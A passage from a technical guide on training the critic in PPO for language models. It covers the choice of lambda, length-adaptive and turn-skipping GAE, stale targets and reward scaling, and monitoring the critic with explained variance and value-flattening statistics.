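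3. **Gradient threshold.** Give the critic its own threshold of 10, separate from the policy's.
4. **Value clipping.** Turn it off for a separate critic that makes one or two passes over each batch. If it has to stay on, set the threshold in proportion to the spread of the returns.
5. **Output range.** Bound the prediction when the reward has known limits, especially if the critic's targets use a $\lambda$ below 1.
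6. **Frozen attention.** Record the gradient norms of the head, attention and remaining layers separately. In an MoE critic, freeze the attention layers if their gradients are persistently the largest.
7. **Categorical loss.** Compare two-hot and HL-Gauss targets with a squared-error critic that already has a suitable learning rate. Start HL-Gauss at 0.75 bins, with a small margin beyond each end of the reward range so that the bell curve is not cut off.

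## Choosing and refreshing the critic's targets

Even with good starting weights and well-behaved gradients, a critic learns only to predict its targets. Each target combines observed reward with the critic's own predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the proportions. A target can also become outdated if the policy, the critic or the reward scale changes before the critic trains on it. Nearly all the language-model experiments below used verifiable rewards, so they are only a partial guide to training with a learned reward model.

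### How much reward reaches an early token

Suppose an answer has $T$ tokens and earns a single reward $R$ at the end, with $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty. Adding the critic's prediction to the GAE advantage gives the target

$$\hat{R}_t = \lambda^{T-t} R + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, V(s_{t+k}).$$

The weights add up to 1, so any weight the reward loses goes to the critic's later predictions. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, at 100 tokens before the end. At 1,000 tokens before the end, it is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, which is effectively zero. The rest of the target is bootstrapped from the critic's own predictions, mostly those for the next few dozen tokens.

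Information about the reward therefore spreads slowly to earlier positions. If a critic stored a separate prediction for each position and matched its targets exactly after every update, the reward would spread backwards by about 20 tokens per update. The prediction at a position 1,000 tokens from the end would need about 50 updates to reflect half of the reward. A neural network can spread this information faster by generalising between positions, but its updates are also much smaller.

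A bootstrapped target also hides errors that all positions share. If the critic overrates every partial answer by 0.5, then 100 tokens from the end the target is too high by 0.497. The critic's prediction differs from the target by only 0.003, so training barely corrects it.

At $\lambda = 1$ the second term disappears and the target is $R$, which contains none of the critic's predictions. Yuan and colleagues give this as a reason for stability as well as accuracy. The critic does ordinary regression on targets that its weights cannot affect. If the targets contained its predictions, each update would also move the targets, and the critic would not be descending a fixed loss.

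The price is variance. If a partial answer succeeds half the time and rewards are 0 or 1, the target is always 0 or 1 and never the correct 0.5. Its variance is 0.25, and even the average of 100 such targets has a standard error of 0.05. A bootstrapped target is much calmer. For a fixed partial answer its variance equals that of the advantage, which Yuan and colleagues write as

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat{A}_t] = \sum_{l} \lambda^{2l}\operatorname{Var}[\delta_{t+l}] + 2\sum_{i<j} \lambda^{i+j}\operatorname{Cov}[\delta_{t+i}, \delta_{t+j}].$$

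If the critic is accurate, the surprises are uncorrelated and the second sum is zero. If the uncertainty about the outcome also resolves evenly over 1,000 tokens, setting $\lambda = 0.95$ reduces the variance to about 1% of its value at $\lambda = 1$.

Reducing noise in the critic's targets is usually not worth adding bias, because regression averages out noise over many answers but learns the bias. The choice matters less when answers are short. The summaries in Huang and colleagues' experiments had at most 53 tokens, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ the score kept about 7% of its weight even at the first token, and KL penalties supplied some observed reward before the final token.

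### A separate lambda for the policy

The policy update uses the same noisy returns but can average over fewer of them, because every batch changes the policy and each answer takes a lot of compute to generate. Yuan and colleagues therefore computed advantages and critic targets separately in VC-PPO, keeping the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 while varying the policy's. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on one attempt, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens.

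| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Every setting below 1 performed better than 1 on all three tests. The differences between 0.95 and 0.99 are too small and inconsistent to favour either.

These runs show that the policy benefits from a lower $\lambda$, but not that the critic needs $\lambda = 1$. Yuan and colleagues label one run as lacking separate $\lambda$ values. That run probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, so its 12.5-point deficit on AIME measures only the effect of lowering the policy's $\lambda$.

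They also argue that using a critic trained with a different $\lambda$ adds no bias to the policy gradient, but their derivation shows this only for the baseline term $-V(s_t)$. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also contains later value predictions, and errors in these bias the gradient, as Schulman and colleagues had shown in 2015. A separate $\lambda$ helps by making these predictions more accurate.

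### A lambda that grows with the answer

A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 looks about 20 tokens ahead whether the answer has 50 tokens or 50,000. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made this window proportional to the answer's length $T$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha T}.$$

Only the policy uses this rule, while the critic keeps $\lambda = 1$. The rule's effect depends heavily on the constant $\alpha$. Yue et al. set it to 0.05, so the window covers 5% of the answer. Hou et al. and Shen et al. adopted the rule with $\alpha = 1.5$. With that value, the final reward keeps $(1 - 1/(1.5T))^T \approx e^{-2/3}$, or about 51%, of its weight across the whole answer, however long it is.

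| Answer length | Rule | $\lambda$ | Reward's weight 100 tokens before the end | Reward's weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Fixed | 0.95 | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.98 | 13% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.9993 | 94% | 51% |
| 10,000 | Fixed | 0.95 | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | $\alpha = 0.05$ | 0.998 | 82% | practically 0 |
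| 10,000 | $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.99993 | 99% | 51% |

The smaller constant relies more on the critic. If the critic underrates all unfinished text by 1, the push towards stopping at the start of the answer is almost 1 with $\alpha = 0.05$ and about 0.49 with $\alpha = 1.5$. But if the critic is accurate and uncertainty resolves evenly, the advantage at the first token has about 2.5% of its full variance with the smaller constant and 55% with the larger. A team that doubts its critic should start near 1.5 and lower the constant only if the critic proves accurate on unfinished answers.

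Yue and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and removed one component of the method at a time. The complete method scored 60 on AIME 2024, and three repeated runs all peaked at 60 or 61. The score was 45 without the length-adaptive rule, 33 without separate $\lambda$ values, and 11 without critic pretraining. Yue and colleagues attribute the score of 33 to the reward's decay on its way to earlier tokens, which implies that the critic in that run used a $\lambda$ below 1. This is the best available evidence for the recipe's choice of $\lambda$ for the critic, although they do not report the shared value they used.

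The drops for the seven components add up to 123 points, but the complete method beats plain PPO by only 55, so the drops do not measure independent contributions. Several components evidently prevent the same collapse, and a team that already has one of them should expect to gain less from adding another.

The length-adaptive rule also has a theoretical flaw. With an accurate critic, GAE adds no bias only if $\lambda$ does not depend on how the answer turns out, but this rule sets $\lambda$ from the final length, which does. Suppose half the continuations of a partial answer succeed and end at 100 tokens in total, while the other half fail and end at 1,000. The outcome becomes clear 50 tokens later. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the good surprise has a weight of $0.8^{50}$, almost zero, and the bad surprise has a weight of $0.98^{50}$, or 0.36. On average, the earlier token looks harmful although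 it was neutral. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the weights are 0.72 and 0.97, so the distortion is much smaller.

### Skipping tokens that the environment wrote

When an agent uses tools, its commands alternate with replies from the environment, which may be thousands of tokens long. Ordinary GAE steps through each reply token by token, so at $\lambda = 0.95$ one long error message is enough to stop the final reward from reaching the commands before it.

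Hou and colleagues let GAE jump over the reply. If $a_{i,N}$ is the last token of the agent's turn $i$ and $a_{i+1,0}$ the first token of its next turn, then

$$\hat{A}(a_{i,N}) = r_t + \gamma V(a_{i+1,0}) - V(a_{i,N}) + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}(a_{i+1,0}).$$

The whole reply now costs a single factor of $\lambda$, and the critic's predictions inside it play no part.

They describe the formula as filtering out the randomness of the environment, which goes too far. If a network failure lowers the critic's prediction from 0.5 to 0.1 by the next turn, the fall of 0.4 still counts against the last command. The benefit of skipping the reply also shrinks as $\lambda$ approaches 1. At exactly 1, the predictions inside the reply cancel, so skipping them changes nothing. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and a 10,000-token trajectory, not skipping a 1,000-token reply would reduce the weight of later surprises by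 only about 6%.

Hou and colleagues compared the token-level critic with coarser ones that assign one value to each turn, but they did not compare the formula with ordinary GAE. After 400 steps, the model trained with the token-level critic solved 89.8% of AIME 2025 problems. The score was 87.3% with a critic that used the prediction at the last token of each turn, and 85.8% with one that averaged each turn's predictions. On the harder BeyondAIME set, the scores were 66.8%, 62.8% and 60.5%, in the same order. These results favour predictions at every token, but they don't isolate the effect of skipping the replies.

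### Four ways for a target to go stale

Even with the right $\lambda$, a target can be out of date. The table lists the causes separately because a remedy for one may not help with another.

| What has changed | Symptom | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic, during several passes over one batch | Value loss falls with each pass and jumps on the next batch | Fewer passes, or new advantages before each pass | Less learning from each answer, or an extra critic evaluation of the batch per pass |
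| The policy, faster than the critic learns | Explained variance (EV) stalls or falls while reward rises; raw advantages average above zero | More critic updates per policy update | More computation and a greater risk of fitting noise |
| The policy, since it wrote the answers | Token probabilities differ widely between the old and current policy | A limit on policy lag, or masking or reweighting of tokens | Idle processors, discarded tokens or a weaker reward signal |
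| The reward scale | A sudden error with the same sign on most tokens | One fixed scale, or a matching adjustment of the value head | A scale fixed in advance, or extra bookkeeping |

A value loss that jumps between batches can also mean that the critic has memorised the previous answers. Many programs shift each batch of advantages to an average of zero, which hides the symptom in the second row unless the team logs the raw advantages first.

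#### Several passes over one batch

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes the usual training loop, which computes advantages and targets once and then makes several passes over the data. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm for training against a learned reward model also computes both once per iteration. Even one pass can involve many updates. The PPO baseline in *VAPO* split 8,192 answers into groups of 512, so by the time the policy trained on the last group, it had already changed 15 times since the advantages were computed.

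A common safeguard is to stop the passes early. According to Shu and colleagues, traditional PPO programs monitor the approximate KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated the answers, and end the update when the divergence grows too large. This limits how far the policy moves on old advantages but does not recompute them.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a more direct remedy in their study of simulated robots. They compared four ways of feeding data to PPO:

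- keep whole stretches of experience together, in the same groups and order on each pass
- keep the stretches whole but assign them to new groups on each pass
- shuffle individual steps and use advantages computed once, as the original PPO program did
- shuffle individual steps and recompute the advantages before each pass

The last of these did best. The researchers concluded that stale advantages can hurt performance and that recomputing them at least partly fixes the problem. On small networks, the extra critic evaluation takes very little compute.

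There appears to be no published test of recomputation on a language model, and there is reason to doubt that the result would carry over. When the critic's $\lambda$ is 1, its target is the observed return, which recomputation doesn't change, so only the policy's advantages would change.

The more serious reason is that, after one pass, the critic has trained on the same answers whose advantages the program would recompute. Suppose it predicted 0.4 for an answer that earned 1, so the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ was 0.6. If training on that answer raises the prediction to 0.7, the recomputed advantage is 0.3, although the success was just as surprising when it happened. A critic that memorised the whole batch would reduce every advantage to zero. Large critics memorise easily because all tokens of an answer share one outcome, whereas the robot tasks gave small networks a reward at nearly every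 step. A language-model team considering recomputation should first measure how much one pass changes the critic's predictions on answers outside the batch. If those predictions hardly change, the new advantages mostly reflect memorisation.

#### A critic that lags behind the policy

Freshly computed targets don't help if the critic learns from them too slowly. A higher critic learning rate is one remedy. Hou and colleagues added another in SAO, which updates the critic twice on each batch for every policy update.

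Reducing the number of critic updates to one lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 95.0% on AIME 2025 and from 74.8% to 69.8% on BeyondAIME. The critic's explained variance was also clearly lower with one update after about 400 steps. SAO began to outperform an improved version of GRPO at about the same point, which makes it more plausible that a better critic caused the gain.

The size of the gain is uncertain. On AIME 2025 it is less than one problem out of 30. When Hou and colleagues trained the critic's attention layers instead of freezing them, the pattern reversed, with a large drop on AIME 2025 and almost none on BeyondAIME. Either the two changes affect easy and hard problems differently, or scores vary by several points from run to run.

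Shen and colleagues use the same ratio, with two critic passes and one policy pass over each batch. A second pass suits a critic with $\lambda = 1$ because its targets do not depend on its predictions, so they remain just as valid. With bootstrapped targets, the second pass would pull the critic back towards its predictions from before the first. In both cases, the second pass doubles the compute used to train the critic and increases the risk that it memorises. The improvement in SAO does not establish that three or four passes would help further.

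#### Answers from older policies

Many large runs generate answers and train at the same time, so that processors do not wait for the slowest answer. The policy then trains on answers generated by an earlier version of itself. *COPC* (2026) describes the usual PPO setup, which uses probability ratios between the current and older policies and estimates advantages with GAE. The ratios correct the policy's loss, but the critic's targets still contain the older policy's returns.

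V-trace is a method for correcting the targets themselves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents it as a way to estimate the value of one policy from another's data. In its standard form the target is

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t}\Big(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1} c_i\Big)\,\rho_k\,\delta_k, \qquad \rho_k = \min\Big(\bar\rho,\, \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\mu(a_k \mid s_k)}\Big), \qquad c_i = \lambda \min\Big(\bar c,\, \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\Big),$$

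where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answer and $\pi$ the current one. The limits $\bar\rho$ and $\bar c$, usually 1, keep single tokens from dominating. Because of the limit on $\rho_k$, the result is the value of a policy somewhere between the two. *Align and Filter* (2026) uses V-trace to compute advantages for the policy that is about to learn instead of the older policies that gathered the data.

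V-trace is poorly suited to long answers because, with the limits at 1, the product of the $c_i$ can shrink but never grow, even when $\lambda = 1$. In *T1*, token log-probabilities differed by 0.013 on average between training and generation. If increases and decreases balance, a temporal-difference error 1,000 tokens away would keep only about 0.15% of its weight, so V-trace would bring back the decay that $\lambda = 1$ was meant to remove. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that V-trace and GAE performed about equally well on the robot tasks, but they gathered fresh data at each iteration.

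Language-model teams more often discard or limit stale data. In SAO, the generating program may receive new weights partway through an answer, so one answer can come from several policy versions. Hou and colleagues record each token's probability when the model writes it. In the mathematics runs, they drop a token from the policy's loss when its current probability is less than 0.7 times or more than 6 times the recorded one. A VAPO baseline without this rule collapsed after about 90 steps. The critic still learns from the full answers, so the rule protects only the policy.

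Leaving the critic uncorrected is probably safe when the lag is short. In *T1*'s main run, the average reward rose from 0.250 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps, or roughly 0.002 per step. A critic that predicts the value of the previous policy is therefore wrong by about 0.002 on average, compared with variation of about 0.02 between batches. The error grows with the lag, and it can be larger on partial answers where the policy has just learned something.

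#### Keeping track of versions in T1

*T1* describes its order of operations in unusual detail. Each step runs as follows:

1. Separate processors generate the next batch with a single policy version while the trainer works on the current one.
2. The critic evaluates the finished batch, and the program stores its predictions.
3. The critic trains on the batch.
4. The policy trains on the same batch, with advantages computed from the stored predictions.
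5. The program pauses generation and sends out the new policy weights, so that no answer mixes two versions.

The data are therefore always one policy version old. Although the critic trains first, its new predictions do not affect the policy until the next batch, which prevents the leak that recomputation could cause. The clipping range in the value loss is also centred on the stored predictions. If it were centred on the critic's current predictions, it would move with them and never limit anything.

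With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 1 and no KL penalty, every token's target is the final reward. Neither the extra critic update nor the stored predictions can make this target stale, so the one-version policy lag is the only remaining source of staleness. *T1* does not compare this order with any other, so the argument for it is theoretical.

To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, the program starts 560, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the others, so the critic's targets don't include the outcomes of the cancelled attempts. If slow attempts fail more often than fast ones, the critic will overestimate the value of situations that lead to slow attempts. No choice of $\lambda$ can correct this, because the outcomes are missing from the data.

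#### A moving reward scale

The critic's targets can shift even when the answers are fresh and the critic is up to date, because the scale of the reward can change. *T1* avoids this by dividing the number of passed checks by 20 throughout the run. If it had divided by the largest count in each batch, ten passed checks would have earned 0.5 in a batch where that count was 20 and 0.29 in one where it was 35. The divisor came from the task set, where about 90% of tasks have no more than 20 checks. The few tasks with more checks can earn rewards above 1, which a critic with its output bounded at 1 could not represent.

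A learned reward model's scores have no natural unit, so teams often normalise them with a running average and standard deviation. As the policy improves, the average rises, and the same answer gets a lower normalised score. The critic must keep adjusting its predictions even for answers whose raw scores have not changed. It is safer to compute the average and standard deviation once, on answers from the initial policy, and freeze them.

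If the reward scale has to change, a linear value head can be adjusted to match it exactly. Without a KL penalty, changing every final score from $r$ to $ar + c$ changes the correct value from $V$ to $aV + c$. Multiplying the head's weights by $a$ and replacing its bias $b$ with $ab + c$ immediately changes its predictions in the same way. PopArt, used in the 280-billion-parameter red-teaming model, applies this idea at every update.

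Normalising the critic's targets without such care can help or hurt. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested value normalisation on five robot tasks and found it crucial on two, slightly helpful on two and clearly harmful on one. They suspect that it changes how fast the critic learns, so it would partly substitute for tuning the learning rate.

A KL penalty moves the targets less uniformly. The value of a partial answer is the expected score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence expected over the remaining tokens. With $\beta = 0.05$ and 20 units of divergence expected over the whole answer, the penalty lowers the value at the first token by 1. Some RLHF programs adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a set level. If $\beta$ doubles, the correct value falls by another 1 at the first token, by about 0.5 halfway through and by almost nothing at the end. The critic's error is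 then largest at the start of the answer, which distinguishes this cause from a shifted score. With a constant $\beta$, the targets still drift in this way, but more slowly, as the policy moves away from the reference model.

Separate value heads help here, as they do with several rewards. One head predicts the score and the other predicts the future divergence, so a change in $\beta$ takes effect immediately. One can also move the KL term from the reward to the policy's loss, so that the critic predicts only the score. However, the usual form of that loss penalises each token only for its own divergence, not for the later divergence it leads to. The recent runs offer no evidence on either option, because Yuan and colleagues and *T1* both switched the KL penalty off.

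Retraining the reward model mid-run is the hardest case because it can change which answers score well, as well as the zero point and spread of the scores. A team can shift and scale the new scores to match the average and spread of the old ones on a fixed set of answers, then train only the critic for a few batches before resuming policy updates. Matching the scores removes the arbitrary change in zero point and spread, and the extra training lets the critic learn the remaining changes. This requires scoring the fixed set, pausing policy training, and generating answers to train the critic during the pause.

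The closest experiment is a writing task from Hou and colleagues. A language model judged each text for quality and style and gave a reward of 1 if both were satisfactory and 0 otherwise. During training, they changed the rewarded style twice, from cute to melodramatic and then to classical. With SAO's critic, reward recovered faster after each change and reached a higher level than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. An average of 128 rewards should catch up quickly, so the critic's advantage may have come mainly from telling the styles apart. The experiment shows that a critic can follow a change in preferences, but it does not test a change of scale because the rewards were always 0 or 1.

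Some reward adjustments make the scale of the reward depend on how often the policy succeeds. For their 397-billion-parameter model, Shen and colleagues favoured shorter correct answers on prompts where most of the sampled answers were correct. They used the adjusted reward for both the policy and the critic, so the critic predicts the same quantity that the policy receives. But the same correct answer can receive different rewards depending on the other answers in its group, which are not part of the critic's input. This adds noise to the critic's targets, and as more prompts become easy, the adjustment applies more often and the targets drift again.

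## Monitoring the critic during training

The critic's loss is hard to interpret by itself. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy's success rate rises from 50% to 90%, the mean squared error of a critic that always predicts the average reward falls from 0.25 to 0.09, even though its predictions still don't distinguish one answer from another. Explained variance (EV), the first number to log, corrects for this by comparing the critic's errors with the spread of the returns. A critic with a high EV can still give the policy little useful guidance, so a team also needs a few other measurements and an occasional direct test of the critic's predictions. Most of the evidence on this comes from training with verifiable rewards.

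### How to compute explained variance

If $G$ is the observed return from a token and $V$ the critic's prediction there,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}.$$

Suppose four answers have returns of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the critic predicts 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. The errors are 0.2, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.3, with a variance of 0.095. The returns have a variance of 0.25, so EV is 1 − 0.095/0.25 = 0.62. The table shows how this and other measures change with the predictions. The last column uses the mean square of the errors instead of their variance.

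| Predictions | Average prediction | Correlation with returns | EV | EV with mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 5.0 | 0.94 | −10 | −91 |
| Original plus 5 | 5.5 | 0.94 | 0.62 | −99 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The critic in the second row still ranks the answers as well as before, but its predictions are on the wrong scale. A very negative EV with a high correlation therefore suggests this problem, which rescaling the value head can fix.

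The third row is more dangerous because EV does not change. At $\lambda = 1$ every advantage falls by 5, so PPO lowers the probability of tokens in successful and failed answers alike. Centring the advantages in each batch cancels this shift at $\lambda = 1$, but not at lower values of $\lambda$, where the shift is $-5\lambda^{T-t}$ and falls mostly on the last few dozen tokens. A team should therefore plot the average prediction (5.5 in this example) next to the average return (0.5).

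The program should calculate explained variance (EV) from the predictions it stored before the critic trained on the batch, since a critic that has just memorised the batch's targets will score very well on it. It should compare those predictions with observed returns rather than with the critic's training targets. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the targets contain the critic's own predictions, which can raise EV without any gain in accuracy.

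The third concerns runs on several machines. *T1* warns that computing EV on each machine and averaging the results gives a biased figure. Suppose one machine holds answers to easy prompts, with returns of 1, 1, 1 and 0, and another holds answers to hard prompts, with returns of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The critic predicts 0.75 for every answer on the first machine and 0.25 for every answer on the second. Each machine computes an EV of 0 because its predictions do not vary, but EV over all eight answers is 0.25. To avoid this, each machine can send the count, sum and sum of squares of its errors and returns, and the program can combine them before computing the variances. Wrong denominators can cause even larger errors. *T1* found that dividing by the number of small batches instead of the number of tokens inflated another statistic, the gap between training and generation probabilities, by three orders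 of magnitude.

EV is also noisier than you would expect from the number of tokens, because a batch of 512 answers contains only 512 outcomes even if it has ten million tokens. With a learned reward model, a few extreme scores can dominate both variances, and Zheng and colleagues saw the distribution of rewards develop a long tail during ordinary PPO training. A sudden change in EV is therefore a reason to look at a histogram of the scores.

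### The argument for zero as a threshold

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use EV to decide when the policy should rely on the critic. Their argument splits the return into the true value of the partial answer and luck, $G = V^{\pi}(s) + \varepsilon$. Let $R$ be the variance due to luck, $P_A$ the variance of the critic's errors, and $P_B$ the variance of the true values across partial answers. The alternative to the critic is the average return of the batch. It is the same for every partial answer, so its errors have variance $P_B$. Substituting these into the definition gives

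$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{R + P_A}{R + P_B} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so EV is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than those of the batch average. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage has variance $R + P_A$ with the critic and $R + P_B$ with the batch average. When EV is negative, the critic adds noise that the batch average would have avoided.

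The same formula shows why EV has no universal target. A perfect critic has $P_A = 0$ and reaches an EV of $P_B/(P_B + R)$. For predictions made from the prompt alone, with rewards of 0 or 1, this ceiling is 0.64 if half the prompts succeed 90% of the time and half 10%, but only 0.04 if the success rates are 60% and 40%. EV can therefore fall because the prompts have become more alike, even if the critic is just as accurate. Logging the two variances separately makes it possible to tell these cases apart.

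#### Evidence from EVPO

To test whether critic errors cause harm, Pan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery 4-by-4 grid without falling into a hole. After training converged, they added random noise to each of the critic's predictions and trained for another 150 steps. They tested noise with standard deviations of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, compared with an average true value of about 0.5 in size. The policy got steadily worse as the noise grew, and it collapsed completely at a standard deviation of 10.

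This is good causal evidence that a noisy critic harms the policy, but it does not show that the policy suddenly collapses when EV falls below zero. Returns in this game have a variance of at most about 0.3, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers EV by more than 3, to far below zero, yet the policy deteriorated without collapsing. The added noise was independent at every token, so much of it averages out over an answer. A real critic's errors persist from one token to the next and might do more harm at the same EV.

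In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic's explained variance (EV) stayed low for about the first 150 steps of ordinary PPO, while the policy's gradients were large and its success rate was low and erratic. Replacing the critic's predictions with the batch average for the first 50 steps made learning faster and steadier. Training the critic alone for 200 steps before training the policy had a similar effect.

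The full EVPO algorithm chooses between the critic and the average return for each prompt. It samples several answers to the prompt and computes EV from them. If EV is positive, it uses the critic, and otherwise it uses the average return. The critic continues to train in both cases. The table gives the best success rate that each method reached.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Web shopping | Mathematics |
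|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

The gain on Sokoban is large. The gain of 3.7 percentage points over GRPO on mathematics is weak evidence, because each test used only 32 prompts and the difference is little more than one problem. Choosing each run's best checkpoint also favours runs whose scores fluctuate more. Among thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, zero performed best. Higher thresholds led to late collapses, apparently because the policy then needed the critic's more detailed predictions, and lower thresholds slowed early learning.

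The theory concerns EV over the whole distribution, but a handful of answers gives only a noisy estimate, and EV is undefined if they all earn the same reward. A critic that is too high by 5 everywhere can still pass the test. The argument also assumes $\lambda = 1$. Choosing the baseline from the same returns used to compute the advantage makes the baseline depend on the outcome, which introduces some bias that the variance formula does not include. Pan and colleagues did not test learned reward models. For a team that only wants an alarm, an EV that stays below zero over several batches is a more sensible trigger than a single negative reading.

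### High EV without useful guidance

A critic can reach a high EV by recognising easy prompts. In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, a critic that predicts the prompt's success rate at every token has an EV of 0.64, the highest possible from the prompt alone. At $\lambda = 1$, it gives every token of an answer the same advantage. A group baseline does about the same without a second network.

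*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) found this gap in practice. Its PPO critics had an EV of 0.7 to 0.9 on mathematics problems, which the paper took as a sign of good training. The paper then estimated the true value at each reasoning step by having the policy finish the answer 256 times from that point and averaging the rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's average absolute error was 0.11. Group baselines, which assign one value to the whole answer, had errors of 0.15 and 0.18. The VinePPO method, which replaces the critic with the average reward of nine sampled continuations, had an error of 0.03.

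By this measure the critic was better than a group baseline, but it did poorly on a harder test. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. For most of training, it did so little more often than the 20% expected by chance. Many reasoning steps barely affect the outcome, so the steps in some sets must have been nearly tied. But VinePPO's estimates did far better on the same test, so ties probably don't fully explain the critic's poor result. The squared-error critic that Wang and colleagues tested in *TPPO* was also close to chance at predicting whether an answer had become more or less likely to succeed.

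The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer, even though it has more text to judge from there. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect memorisation, because the opening steps of an answer resemble ones the critic has already seen. Their runs went through the questions eight times with eight answers each, which gave the critic many chances to memorise which questions are easy. Computing EV on prompts outside the training set would reveal such memorisation.

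These errors reduced the trained models' accuracy. The PPO and VinePPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% on competition mathematics with VinePPO and 42.8% with PPO. A 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 23.0% with VinePPO and 18.1% with PPO. An EV of 0.7 to 0.9 therefore left considerable room for improvement.

*Hista and Numca* (ICML 2026) turned this kind of comparison into a benchmark. Its State Value Estimation Benchmark collects partial answers from several reasoning domains, estimates their true values by large-scale sampling from a fixed policy, and scores each method by its average absolute error. PPO critics' estimates degenerated towards a coarse group average. The paper proposes two alternatives, one that matches partial answers by the numbers they contain and one that groups them by the model's hidden states. Both improved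 training with several reinforcement learning algorithms.

Average absolute error can also be misleading when monitoring a critic. If values rarely change within an answer, a critic that never changes its prediction can have a low average error and still miss the few steps that decide the outcome, so the error on those steps needs to be measured separately.

### Value flattening

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared a critic's predictions with sampled values at successive points in answers to mathematics problems. The sampled values often jumped, while the critic's predictions hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The paper called this failure value flattening. It occurred at several stages of training, for both correct and incorrect answers. It also appeared in FrozenLake, where the predictions became smoother and less accurate as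 the grid grew.

They propose two causes. The first is the shape of the loss when every token has the same target. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$, $\bar v$ the average prediction over an answer of $T$ tokens, and $R$ now stands for the answer's reward, then

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - \bar v)^2 .$$

The second term penalises any variation within the answer. The other proposed cause is repetition. Neighbouring partial answers differ by one token, so their hidden states and gradients are similar, and thousands of nearly identical updates pull their predictions together.

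The first explanation is incomplete, because the loss is still lower for correct predictions than for flat ones. Suppose a step halfway through an answer decides the outcome and goes right half the time. The correct prediction is 0.5 before the step and 1 or 0 after it. On a successful answer the average prediction is 0.75, so the squared error of that average and the variance penalty are both 0.0625, and the loss is 0.125. Failed answers give the same loss. A critic that predicts 0.5 throughout has no variance penalty, but its loss is 0.25. The penalty may still slow learning while the critic cannot yet recognise the decisive step.

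#### Training on fewer tokens

The proposed remedy, SP³O, applies the value loss at only three points in each answer, after 30%, 60% and 90% of the tokens, with a fourth at 95% for answers of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token for the policy update. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 45.6% with SP³O, 37.6% with ordinary PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.5% with SP³O, 48.5% with PPO and 47.9% with GRPO.

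The critic's mean squared error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the 30%, 60% and 90% points. The new critic was trained at exactly these points, so these reductions may overstate the improvement elsewhere.

An ablation with three randomly placed points per answer makes the mechanism less clear. Accuracy was 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues take this as support for wide spacing, since random points can fall close together. But in an answer of several thousand tokens, three random points are usually hundreds of tokens apart, which should already remove most of the repetition, so the fixed positions apparently help for some other reason too. Covering the end matters for long answers, since adding the fourth point reduced the share of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

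#### Two numbers that detect flattening

Li and colleagues also provide two statistics that need no extra sampling. The first, response AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher average prediction than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is the share of the variation in predictions that lies within answers:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i T_i\,(\bar v_i - \bar v)^2}{\sum_{i,t} (v_{i,t} - \bar v)^2}.$$

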